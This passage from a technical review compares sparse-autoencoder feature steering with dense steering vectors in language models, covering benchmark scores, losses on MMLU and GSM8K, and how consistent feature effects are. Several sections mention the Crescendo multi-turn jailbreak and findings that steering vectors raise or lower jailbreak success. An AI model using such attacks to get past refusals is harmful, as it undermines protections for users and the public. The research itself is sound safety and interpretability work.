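The composite score can't distinguish ruined replies from replies that lack the concept, but it does limit how often steering could have worked. A reply with a zero on any rating scores 0, and any other reply scores between 1 and 2. The share of replies that avoided a zero is therefore between half the average score and the full average. That share is between 8% and 17% for SAE features, 12% and 24% for mean-difference vectors, and 27% and 54% for ReFT-r1. So at least five out of six feature-steered replies scored a zero on at least one rating, even though the steering strength was chosen separately for each concept.

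Such a low success rate also makes the choice of steering strength unreliable. If one reply in eight succeeds, a set of five replies will contain no successes about half the time, which leaves little basis for picking one strength over another. For a method that succeeds on 40% of replies, this would happen only 8% of the time. Weak methods therefore probably score slightly lower than they should.

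The curves of concept score against instruction score are more informative about side effects. Wu and colleagues found that each increase in strength lowered the instruction score for every method. ReFT-r1, a dense vector trained for steering, had the highest concept score at any given instruction score, in both models and at all layers tested, so it got more of the concept into the text for the same loss of relevance. This is the clearest result on side effects in AxBench, and it comes close to the comparison at equal effect described earlier. Wu and colleagues draw no such conclusion about mean-difference vectors and features.

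Later work with separate scores points in two directions. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B, features had about half the effect of mean-difference vectors and did about half the harm, so there they lost mainly by failing to express the concept. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark that also rates how varied the steered replies are, has the opposite pattern:

| Method | Concept | Fluency | Instruction | AxBench-style score |
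|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.99 | 2.00 | 1.66 | 1.77 |
| SAE (top-k) | 0.96 | 1.46 | 1.56 | 0.67 |
| Mean difference | 0.75 | 1.63 | 1.59 | 0.56 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.59 | 1.60 | 1.63 | 0.37 |

Here the SAE method expressed the concept more and wrote less fluently. Relative to prompting, which had perfect fluency, it lost 0.54 points of fluency for 0.96 points of concept, and the mean difference lost 0.37 for 0.75. The losses per point of concept, 0.56 and 0.49, are practically tied. Most of these scores also have large uncertainties, of about 0.3, and the reversal of ReFT-r1's position is another reason not to read much into either ranking. *MAxBench* does show that an SAE method can score higher on the composite while doing more damage to the text.

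None of these scores cover abilities that the instructions don't call on, such as arithmetic.

### How far the labels are to blame

Wu and colleagues blamed the features' poor scores partly on Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which tend to describe features in terms of particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

They tried to fix this by using the 144 training examples to find the dictionary feature that best detected each concept, instead of relying on the labels. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. So the labels were often poor guides to what the features respond to, but choosing features that detected the concepts better did not improve steering. Two re-runs that chose features in other ways scored much higher. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports a nearly threefold improvement, and Jørgensen and Hansen came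 close to a fine-tuning baseline.

Jørgensen and Hansen also checked the original result by steering with 100 randomly chosen features, using their Neuronpedia labels, and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's. But when they read the outputs, they found that the judge had given a concept score of 0 to several replies that were on or very near the labeled topic. Each such mistake reduces the reply's overall score to 0.

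The way the benchmark applied the features seems to have mattered less. AxBench steers by adding a feature's decoder direction. When Wu and colleagues instead set the feature's activation to a fixed value, as Templeton and colleagues had done, the average score fell to 0.088. Oddly, small settings raised the concept score and lowered the instruction score, as large ones did. Wu and colleagues also tried taking each feature's maximum activation from their own data instead of Neuronpedia's, which made little difference.

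A deeper problem with a shared list of concepts is that unsupervised methods generally discover different features, as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) points out. The paper's steering test therefore uses each dictionary's own concepts and trains mean-difference vectors to match them. Someone who has found an interesting feature and wants to know whether a dense copy of it would steer more cleanly needs this design, whereas AxBench is for a user who has a concept in mind and wants a direction for it.

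A dictionary is meant to spare users from collecting examples for each new concept, but dense vectors can also be produced without them. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 vectors for about 16,000 concepts, then fine-tuned a model to generate such a vector from a concept's description alone. On concepts left out of its training, the generated vectors scored 0.415 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.466 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, while dictionary features scored 0.151 and 0.191 at those layers. The generated vectors did worse than vectors trained on examples, which scored 0.509 and 0.630. The new concepts also came from the same kind of list as the training concepts, so it's unclear how well the method would work for a very different kind of concept.

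### Comparisons outside AxBench

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) had earlier measured both the success of interventions and the coherence of the resulting text, using four models, ten topics and 210 prompts. SAE features, probes and steering vectors all needed large edits before the topic appeared reliably, and edits of that size tended to make the text less coherent. Lens-based methods, which use the directions a model uses to output particular words, did best among the interventions on simple, concrete topics. Prompting did better still. Feature labels were a problem in this study too, because they can easily mix up related topics such as coffee and beans.

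The SAE edits in this study carried an extra cost. Instead of adding a decoder direction to the stream, Bhalla and colleagues changed the feature's value and passed on the SAE's reconstruction,

h ← c + z₁d₁ + … + αdᵢ + … + z_F d_F

without restoring the part of h that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Even if α equals the feature's original value, so that nothing is being steered, the later layers receive ĥ in place of h. Some of the lost coherence must therefore come from the SAE's reconstruction error. It says little about the decoder direction, which one can add without losing anything.

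Dictionary features might do better when many are used at once. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses gradient ascent to search for a good combination of sparse features, and applies it to the queries, the vectors a transformer's attention uses to look up earlier tokens. The task was to generate text at one of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts learning goals from remembering facts to creating something new. On AxBench's scale, the method scored highest at five of the six levels. At the "understand" level, it scored 0.950, compared with 0.907 for an optimized dense vector and 0.752 for contrastive activation addition, a mean-difference method. Optimizing a dense vector was therefore enough to get most of the improvement over contrastive activation addition, 0.155 of the 0.198 points. The gains at the higher levels came from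 expressing the target level better, with no loss of fluency or relevance, so they don't indicate that the sparse method had fewer side effects.

The wider literature doesn't favor either approach on specificity, meaning a targeted change with little spillover into unrelated behavior. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) rated families of steering methods on several criteria and gave mean-difference, optimized and dictionary-based steering the same good mark for specificity. The mark means that papers have commonly demonstrated specificity for that family, so it can't show which family is more specific.

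For a comparison at equal damage, we have to look to image generation. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) steered Stable Diffusion 1.5, which turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps. For each of 296 pairs of prompts, such as one for a cat and one for a tiger, they pushed the first picture's activations toward the second's in the region to be edited. To get the dictionary direction, they encoded both sets of activations, subtracted one set of feature values from the other, and decoded the result. For the dense direction, they subtracted the average activations, which gives an ordinary mean-difference vector.

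They then varied the strength and measured two things. CLIP similarity, from a model trained on images and captions, shows how well the picture matches the target prompt. LPIPS is a measure of how different two pictures look, and here it gives the distance from the unsteered picture. By interpolating between strengths, Yeung and colleagues could read off how much closer each method got to the target at the same distance from the original:

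| Method | Gain at distance 0.15 | Gain at distance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Best dictionary | 0.198 | 0.387 |
| Their own dictionary (ReSAE) | 0.184 | 0.337 |
| Mean difference, no dictionary | 0.139 | 0.319 |
| Worst dictionary | 0.099 | 0.204 |

The plain mean difference ranked seventh of ten methods at the smaller distance and fifth at the larger. Its 95% interval at the smaller distance ran from 0.018 to 0.259, which includes every other method's estimate. Most of the differences between methods were within the margin of error, and the one clear difference was between two dictionaries. If a dictionary removes impurities from a mean difference, the benefit was too small to detect with 296 pairs.

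The result applies only loosely to feature steering in language models. Each dictionary direction combined all the features whose values differed between the two pictures, so the experiment did not test single features with single labels. The distance measure also counts wanted changes, such as those that turn a cat into a tiger, along with unwanted ones.

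## How much does feature steering harm unrelated abilities?

Feature steering can make a model much worse at unrelated tasks. Two research groups found losses of 9 to 33 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Steering with dense vectors also reduces accuracy, often by less, but researchers have mostly tested it on different models, at different strengths and for different behaviors. Very few experiments have directly compared the damage from the two methods.

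### Exam questions under Auto Steer

Goodfire, an interpretability company, offers a tool called Auto Steer that turns a written description of a behavior into a feature intervention. It generates examples with and without the behavior, finds SAE features that distinguish the two sets, searches for a good activation value for each, and returns a short list of features and values to apply together. Like a mean-difference vector, Auto Steer depends on contrasting examples, but the SAE's dictionary restricts which directions it can use.

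*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) used Auto Steer to push Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B toward 14 behaviors, such as being funny, concise or misleading. While steered, the models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each of 57 subjects, and reasoned in writing before each answer. GPT-4o mini rated how well each response showed the behavior and how coherent it was, each out of 5. For comparison, the researchers also tested prompting for the behavior, prompting combined with Auto Steer, and a control with neither.

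| Model | Condition | Behavior | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Control | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B | Prompt and Auto Steer | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B | Control | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B | Prompt and Auto Steer | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

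The small model's accuracy was 19.9 points lower with Auto Steer than with prompting, and the large model's was 13.5 points lower. Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy, so the small model lost about half of its margin over guessing.

Prompting and Auto Steer did not change the behavior equally, however. On the 70B model, the prompt raised the behavior score by only 0.02 over the control and, unsurprisingly, did no harm. The combined condition on the 8B model is more informative because it produced more of the behavior than Auto Steer alone but lost less accuracy. The behavior therefore can't account for all of the accuracy lost with Auto Steer alone.

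The damage also varied widely between behaviors. MMLU questions already call for diplomatic and analytical answers, and steering the 8B model to be diplomatic, concise or persuasive left its accuracy at about 61%. Steering it to be emotional or humorous cut accuracy to 33.3% and 32.2%. Steering it to be "educational and accessible" cut accuracy to 24.7%, no better than guessing, although one would expect an educational style to suit an exam. When the prompt also asked for that style, accuracy under the same steering rose to 50.9%. This may be because the prompt already activates some of the features, which leaves less for Auto Steer to add.

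Some of the lost accuracy may reflect incoherent output rather than lost knowledge. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it didn't put an answer in the required tag, and missing tags were strongly associated with incoherent text. Their accuracy scores therefore don't distinguish between the two problems. Both are equally bad for a user, but incoherence might go away at a lower steering strength. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the vendor's default strength, which they suggest may also explain why the two models lost different amounts of accuracy.

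The study shows that one way of steering with features substantially harms unrelated abilities. It did not test dense vectors, so we don't know how much a mean-difference vector for humor would have lowered performance on the same questions.

### A feature for refusal

The same problem had appeared two years earlier with a single feature. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They asked it for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of its refusal, and these became the candidates. They then fixed candidates at a value of 12, measured refusals on 250 test prompts, and kept the feature that raised refusals most consistently.

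This procedure avoids two weaknesses of earlier comparisons. The researchers chose the feature for its effect on the model's output, whereas AxBench chose features by their labels. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back to the stream, so this error can't explain the damage, as it partly does in Bhalla and colleagues' experiments. But they steered after the sixth layer because their SAE had the lowest training loss there, and another layer might have worked better.

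The table gives results on WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe requests, some of them disguised, and on three tests of ability. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K of grade-school math problems.

| Condition | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
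| Safety prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 63.8% | 69.1% |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

The feature worked as O'Brien and colleagues intended, and it also helped against Crescendo, an attack that works toward a harmful request over several turns. The attack's average success rate fell from 55.9% to 42.7% with the feature set to 10, and to 32.6% with it set to 12. The safety prompt lowered the rate to 29.4% with almost no loss of accuracy, but it stopped far fewer of the single-turn requests than the feature did.

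The steered model scored lower because it gave more wrong answers; O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in any of the three tests. On MMLU, the model developed a strong preference for option C, and its accuracy fell in every group of subjects, including mathematics.

Attention steering makes some of the model's attention heads, the parts that look up earlier tokens, concentrate on the safety prompt. It raised refusals of unsafe requests to almost the same level as the feature at 10, so the side effects of the two methods can be roughly compared. Attention steering lowered the MMLU score by 12.5 points and GSM8K by 13.4, while the feature lowered them by 10.2 and 12.5. The feature lowered TruthfulQA more (4.9 points against 1.2) but caused fewer refusals of safe requests. Overall, the two methods did about as much harm for this behavior. Attention steering doesn't use a dense vector, though,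 so this comparison doesn't show whether features cause fewer side effects than dense vectors.

The loss of accuracy is probably not specific to refusal features. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these features may be "more deeply entangled with general language model capabilities than previously understood," but when they amplified a feature for Western philosophy in the same model, accuracy fell even further. In one answer, the model wrote that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They concluded that the losses reflect a general limitation of feature steering.

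The strength of steering may matter as much as its direction. Raising the feature's value from 10 to 12 tripled the loss on MMLU, from 10.2 to 32.8 points, and nearly quadrupled the loss on GSM8K, while refusals of unsafe requests rose by only 5.4 points. Any large addition to the residual stream weakens the rest of it, so some of this damage could occur even if the model handled refusal and arithmetic separately. Steering with a random vector of the same length would help show how much of the damage comes from strength alone.

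The result also held for Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with a refusal feature raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.8% to 80.0%, but accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1% on MMLU and from 68.7% to 64.6% on TruthfulQA. O'Brien and colleagues proposed steering only when a classifier is unsure whether a prompt is safe, which would leave most ordinary questions unsteered.

### Social bias and dangerous knowledge

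In a 2024 case study at Anthropic, Durmus and colleagues also tested whether steering with features could reduce social biases in Claude 3 Sonnet. Sprejer and colleagues report that steering in that study had unpredictable off-target effects, reduced coherence at extreme values, and varied in effectiveness by feature and test. O'Brien and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that a good description of when a feature fires can fail to predict what steering with it does. A user who picks a feature by its label therefore can't assume that steering with it will change only the bias named in the label.

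The best evidence that steering with features causes fewer side effects comes from unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tested this on two small Gemma chat models, using biology questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Intervening on a single biology feature made the model fail some of these questions, with minimal side effects outside biology.

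Setting the feature to zero didn't work. Its activation had to be scaled to a negative value, outside the range it reaches in ordinary text.

One feature covered only part of the dangerous material. When Farrell and colleagues changed several features at once, they removed more topics, but the side effects became at least as large as those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU trains the model's weights to produce random activations on dangerous text while keeping activations on other text close to the original ones. The single feature had fewer side effects partly because it removed less.

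RMU uses no dictionary, but it changes the model's weights rather than adding a steering vector. It can therefore treat dangerous text and other text differently, whereas a constant vector shifts both in the same way. Its side effects also depend on the training data. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), a follow-up that changes features only under certain conditions, used Wikipedia text as RMU's training data for what to preserve. The paper acknowledges that this may have led the RMU models to treat all of biology as dangerous, which would make features look better by comparison.

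### What dense vectors cost

Steering with dense vectors has mostly caused smaller losses on capability tests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used contrastive activation addition to compute mean-difference vectors for six models. For three of the steered behaviors, they measured accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, at steering strengths of −1.5 and 1.5.

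| Model | MMLU, unsteered | Largest fall | Largest rise | Largest change on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.6% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 7B | 59.6% | 8.5 | – | 3.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 46.1% | 3.2 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 78.2% | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7% | 1.5 | – | 0.0 |

Steered Llama 7B lost accuracy in all six settings, by 6.0 points on average, so Li and colleagues are too generous in describing its performance as virtually unchanged. Steering in either direction lowered accuracy, so the loss probably came from disturbing the model rather than from the behaviors themselves.

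Several of the other results are weak evidence about side effects. Gemma's 22.0% is below chance, so it had no measurable ability to lose. Qwen 7B started 20 points below a smaller Qwen model, which suggests that the test underestimated its unsteered ability. Its 12.3-point gain may only mean that steering made it answer in a more usable form. Each of the four Qwen models had the same TriviaQA score in every setting, to one decimal place, so the vectors may have hardly affected those answers.

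Steering that changes MMLU scores only slightly can still have large effects elsewhere. Li and colleagues tested whether steering made the models easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests). With simple attack prompts, some vectors raised the success rate by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50, although none was meant to affect refusal. In five of the six models, a vector's overlap with the model's refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on one attack's success rate. Removing the overlapping part reduced the changes by only 15% to 25% on average in these models, which might be because later layers restore some of the effect or because refusal involves more than one direction.

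Raj tested how much a dense vector can change a model's behavior when the loss of accuracy on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests is limited to 1, 3 or 5 points. The study covers four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviors, including flattery, refusal and hallucination. Raj steered each behavior up and down in each model, for a total of 56 cases, and applied all three limits in each case.

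When harm to unrelated abilities was limited to 1 percentage point, 32 of the 56 cases had no useful setting. In the other 24, the behavioral effect held up on new questions 23 times, but only 9 settings (37.5%) also stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 nonzero settings (72.7%) passed both checks, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 (76.8%) did. Some of the failures at 1 point are probably statistical noise, since the test was so strict. Across all settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12 percentage points, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

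The 3-point settings did more damage on other tests, lowering GSM8K accuracy by an average of 10.2 points and raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6%. Each GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 results showed a clear loss on their own. But the average loss is close to the 12.5 points that O'Brien and colleagues' model lost with its refusal feature set to 10. Mathematics problems may reveal damage that four-option multiple-choice questions hide, because they require a chain of correct steps.

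### What the studies can and can't compare

The gap between Auto Steer's loss of 13.5 points and Raj's limit of 3 doesn't show that features do more damage than dense vectors. Raj chose strengths because they preserved accuracy on MMLU, while Sprejer and colleagues accepted a default. Weaker feature steering might also have stayed within 3 points. Sprejer and colleagues' models also had to write out their reasoning under steering, which gives errors time to build up, whereas Raj scored MMLU as plain multiple choice.

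Research on feature steering and research on dense-vector steering are most comparable on refusal, but even there the steering effects don't match. O'Brien and colleagues' feature at 10 raised refusals of unsafe requests by 32 points. Raj's vectors meant to increase refusal lowered MMLU scores only slightly, but they also failed to increase refusal in free text, where the average refusal score was 2.51 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.62 without steering.

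The experiments by Sprejer and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues show that feature steering can harm unrelated abilities. Neither study tested a dense vector, so they don't show that feature steering does more harm than dense steering. Farrell and colleagues found that steering with a group of features can do as much collateral damage as fine-tuning, or more. Comparing features with dense vectors requires experiments that ran both on the same model.

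*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) compares how features, contrastive activation addition and other methods affect general ability over a wide range of strengths. Up to a strength of about 40, features raised perplexity more than the other methods did. Beyond that, every method did more damage as strength increased, and accuracy on MMLU and a harder version of it declined similarly. At low strengths, features and contrastive activation addition slightly improved scores on the harder version.

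The early rise in perplexity is evidence that steering with features does more harm, but the comparison is at equal strength, so features may also have had more of the intended effect. MMLU scores declined similarly with both kinds of direction, so they are not evidence that either protects knowledge better.

Yang and colleagues also measured the intended effect, but here they scored damage to relevance and fluency rather than to knowledge. They chose each method's strength using English prompts and kept it fixed for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma-2-2B, the two methods were nearly tied in English, but in the other languages the combined loss of relevance and fluency per point of concept gain rose to 3.4 for features and 3.8 for mean-difference vectors, a small advantage for features. On Gemma-2-9B, the loss hardly changed for features and rose to 1.6 for the vectors,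 but it was still lower for the vectors.

Yang and colleagues combined several side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, bias and refusal. In both models, no steering method, whether it used sparse-autoencoder features or dense vectors, expressed a concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage. This held in more than 99% of a million random weightings of the side effects.

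## Does a feature that responds to one concept also cause one effect?

A feature that responds to one concept can have several effects. To find out what a feature causes, researchers have to change its activation and compare the model's behavior before and after. Most people who call a feature monosemantic have looked only at what activates it. The purity argument depends on the feature's effects being limited to the same concept, but standard SAE training doesn't ensure this.

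### How later layers turn one direction into many effects

Let R_c stand for everything the model does after the steered layer in context c, ending with the logits. Steering then changes the logits by

Δℓ = R_c(h + αv) − R_c(h) ≈ α J_c v

where J_c is a matrix of sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one logit per small change in one number of the stream, so the approximation holds for small α. If J_c were the same in every context, one direction would always have one effect. That was nearly true of the one-layer model in which Bricken and colleagues found their Arabic feature.

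In a deeper model, J_c depends on the prompt. Suppose steering toward weddings adds 1 to the inputs of two later units, which output zero for any negative input. One unit promotes words about parties and the other promotes words about prayer. In a guest list, their inputs might be 0.5 and −3. Steering raises these to 1.5 and −2, so the party unit's output rises by 1 and the prayer unit's stays at zero. In a sermon, where the inputs might be −3 and 0.5, the same steering raises the prayer unit's output by 1 and leaves the party unit's at zero.

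Attention can make the difference larger. Some attention heads copy an earlier word into the prediction, so a feature that strengthens copying could promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that removing a feature always moves the stream along the same line, but the later layers can turn that movement into a different change in the logits each time. The argument also applies to mean-difference vectors, because J_c acts on a direction in the same way wherever it came from.

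### Effects on the text a model writes

Chalnev and colleagues' comparison of steered and unsteered text, described earlier as a measure of side effects, also shows whether a feature does what its label suggests. They steered with each feature of an SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in turn, generated 896 passages of 32 tokens, and recorded how much every feature's average activation on the text changed. These changes reflect what steering made the model write, but don't capture internal disturbances that didn't affect the text.

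| What the steered feature fires on | Largest rises in average activation |
|---|---|
| Months after a day, as in "1st of January" | No clear pattern (4.58); the number two (1.38); space before a number (1.31); last digit of a year (0.98) |
| The word "say" | No clear pattern (1.57); no clear pattern (1.48); "hello" (0.82); start of a sentence giving a plan (0.65) |
| Weddings and marriage | Wedding invitations and venues (2.42); the steered feature itself (2.35); no clear pattern (1.06) |

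Steering with the month feature makes the model write the digits of years rather than more months. Chalnev and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a year often follows a day and a month. The feature detects a point in a date and promotes what usually comes next. The "say" feature similarly raises a feature for "hello" and another for opening quotation marks. The wedding feature, by contrast, does roughly what its label suggests. Chalnev and colleagues picked the month example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

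The largest change from steering with the month feature was a rise of 4.58 in a feature that is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning. This was more than three times the next largest change. The same feature also rose more than any other under steering with "say". Part of the rise may be a general response to steering, since a linear fit to the effects of 50,000 steering vectors gave this feature a rise of 0.34 that didn't depend on the vector. The rest needs another explanation. The size of the change is also hard to interpret because activations have no common scale across features, so a rise of 4.58 in a feature that is often strongly active could matter less than a rise of 1 in a rare one.

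Comparing decoder directions doesn't reliably show which features have similar effects. In an early experiment on a 2-billion-parameter model from the first Gemma series, Chalnev and colleagues started from a wedding feature and looked for related features in two ways, by similar effects and by similar decoder directions. Five features, including "husband" and "wife", turned up in both searches. Eleven more, including "bride and groom", "venue" and "photography", turned up only in the search by effects, and two only in the search by directions. The researchers judged by eye which features were related, so the counts are rough.

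### Detecting a word and promoting it

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* uses separate scores for what a feature detects and what it causes. Both start from the logit lens, which multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix. This gives a list L of the 20 tokens that the direction would promote most if it reached the output unchanged.

The input score compares this list with the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly:

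input score = (top-activating tokens that are in L) / (all top-activating tokens)

For the output score, the researchers gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and greatly amplified the feature. They took the token in L that the model then ranked highest and computed

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. When a token ranks near the top, the first factor in P is almost 1, so the score is close to the probability that steering gives to the most likely expected word.

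A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B detects the word "primary" well but steers badly. Its input score is 0.82, and its output score is 0.000005. At medium steering strength, the model continued "She saw a" with a sentence about a teacher, and at high strength it repeated "school". The feature made the model produce text that would be likely to follow "primary", much as the month feature made it produce text that would be likely to follow a day and a month.

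A layer-22 feature for "hair" shows the opposite pattern. Its input score is 0, meaning that none of the tokens that activate it most are on its list of hair words, but its output score is 0.81. When steered with it at a suitable strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At high strength, the model repeated "hair". A user looking for a hair feature by reading the passages that activate each feature might never find this one.

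The researchers scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Between these two regions, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both measures, and those that did often promoted a word that commonly appears with the detected word instead of the detected word itself. Steering with a feature for "contact" produced "lenses", and one for "have" produced "been".

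These scores explain why a label based on activations can be a poor guide to steering, and choosing features by output score improves results on AxBench. But the score measures only whether amplifying a feature promotes the words on one list after one prompt, so a low score doesn't mean that the feature has many effects. The month feature, for example, could reliably produce years and still score near zero. Features with high scores could also have side effects, because the score doesn't cover words outside the list.

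### The shape of a feature's effects

Hoang and colleagues tested consistency by removing the same feature in many contexts and checking whether the logits changed in the same direction each time. They used three SAEs trained on the stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. One uses the ReLU design described earlier, one (TopK) keeps a fixed number of features active, and one (Matryoshka BatchTopK) learns nested dictionaries of increasing size.

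They expected the result to depend on what the feature does, and borrowed the terms "value" and "pointer" from programming to describe two kinds of feature. A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as a link to France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as "repeat the word that came next last time". A value-like feature might make the same words more likely in every prompt, but a pointer-like feature could hardly do so, because the right word changes with the prompt.

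Hoang and colleagues used five tasks to find both kinds:

- **Copying:** a string of random words appears twice, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
- **Word labels:** the prompt assigns a label to each set of trigger words, and the model has to find the triggers among other words and give the label.
- **Made-up rules:** the prompt states rules such as "every storpist is a stopin", and the model has to apply them.
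- **Translation:** the model translates a word after seeing a few examples, so it needs both the pattern in the prompt and its own vocabulary.
- **City facts:** the model names the country of a city.

For the first four tasks, the features selected were those active on at least 90% of the examples and not tied to particular prompts. There were between 4 and 78 per task and SAE, and 239 in total, counting a feature once for each task that selected it. Removing all the features in a set at once showed that the model uses them. Without the nine selected TopK features, accuracy on word labels fell from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

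For city facts, a mask was trained to find features that could change a city's country without changing its language or continent. It selected 19,382 features across the three SAEs. Excluding the 45% that had a measurable effect in too few contexts left 10,632.

For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active. In each context, they ran the model once on the SAE's reconstruction and once on the same reconstruction with the feature set to zero. Subtracting the first run's logits from the second's gives one vector per context, and so a set of vectors for each feature. Both runs contain the same SAE reconstruction error, so it can't cause the difference between them.

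They then scaled every arrow to length 1 and averaged the cosine over all pairs:

agreement = average of cos(Δℓₐ, Δℓ_b) over all pairs of contexts a and b

If agreement was at least 0.80, they classified the effect as a single direction. If not, they tested other shapes in a fixed order: one line with arrows pointing both ways, several separate directions, and a cloud confined to a few dimensions. Adding up their counts for the three SAEs gives:

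| Shape of the cloud | Value-like features | Pointer-like features |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| One line, both ways | 14 (0.1%) | 0 |
| Several separate directions | 12 (0.1%) | 0 |
| A few dimensions | 2,032 (19.1%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Diffuse | 2,589 (24.4%) | 74 (31.0%) |
| No shape supported | 5,960 (56.1%) | 159 (66.5%) |

Only 28 of the 10,871 tested features had effects in a single consistent direction. Such features were rare in all three designs, although their share among value-like features ranged from 0.06% for the ReLU SAE to 1.2% for TopK. Value-like features were more orderly than pointer-like ones, but mainly because their effects more often stayed within a few dimensions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might make rival countries more likely, shift the language the model associates with a place, or change the grammar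 of what follows, depending on the wording of the prompt. Steering along one direction could therefore change several related outputs.

The 0.80 threshold is strict, so the table probably makes features look less reliable than they are. For many arrows of length 1, the average cosine between an arrow and the group's mean direction is the square root of the agreement. An agreement of 0.80 therefore corresponds to about 0.89 on a stability measure like Duan's. A feature with an agreement of 0.60 would fail the test for a single direction, even though its stability would be 0.77, which might be good enough for many uses.

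The value-like group is also loosely defined. In the ReLU SAE, the mask selected 12,900 features, a fifth of the dictionary, and it is unlikely that all of them represent countries. Many may contribute only a little as part of a group, and their individual effects could be mostly noise. The study also covers only one layer of one small model.

Most importantly for steering, removing a feature is a different test from adding a large vector. Removal subtracts the feature's existing contribution, zᵢdᵢ, only where the feature was already active. Steering adds αdᵢ at every position, including those where the feature would normally be inactive, and often at several times its natural maximum. Other features may compensate for a small removal but not for a large addition. A very large addition might even have a more consistent effect, because rescaling leaves little of the original context for the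 later layers to respond to. The model that wrote "school school school" would probably have done so after almost any prompt. Hoang and colleagues' results therefore show that a feature's ordinary contribution varies with context, which makes variation under moderate steering likely, but they don't measure that variation.

### Are the most active features the cleanest?

If some features had to be impure, one might hope that they would be minor ones. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs of seven designs, sampling over 28,000 features, and ranked the features in each SAE by dominance:

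dominance of feature i = average over inputs of zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_F)

Features' average shares of all activation can be very uneven. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often, out of thousands, accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input.

One experiment tested whether a feature responds to a single concept. A language model described the feature from passages that strongly activated it. A judge then saw only the description and three new passages, on which the feature's activation was low, medium and high, and had to rank the passages by activation. Random guessing would get the full order right one time in six. Ranking is harder than saying whether the feature fires at all, and it can reveal when a description covers only one of two unrelated triggers.

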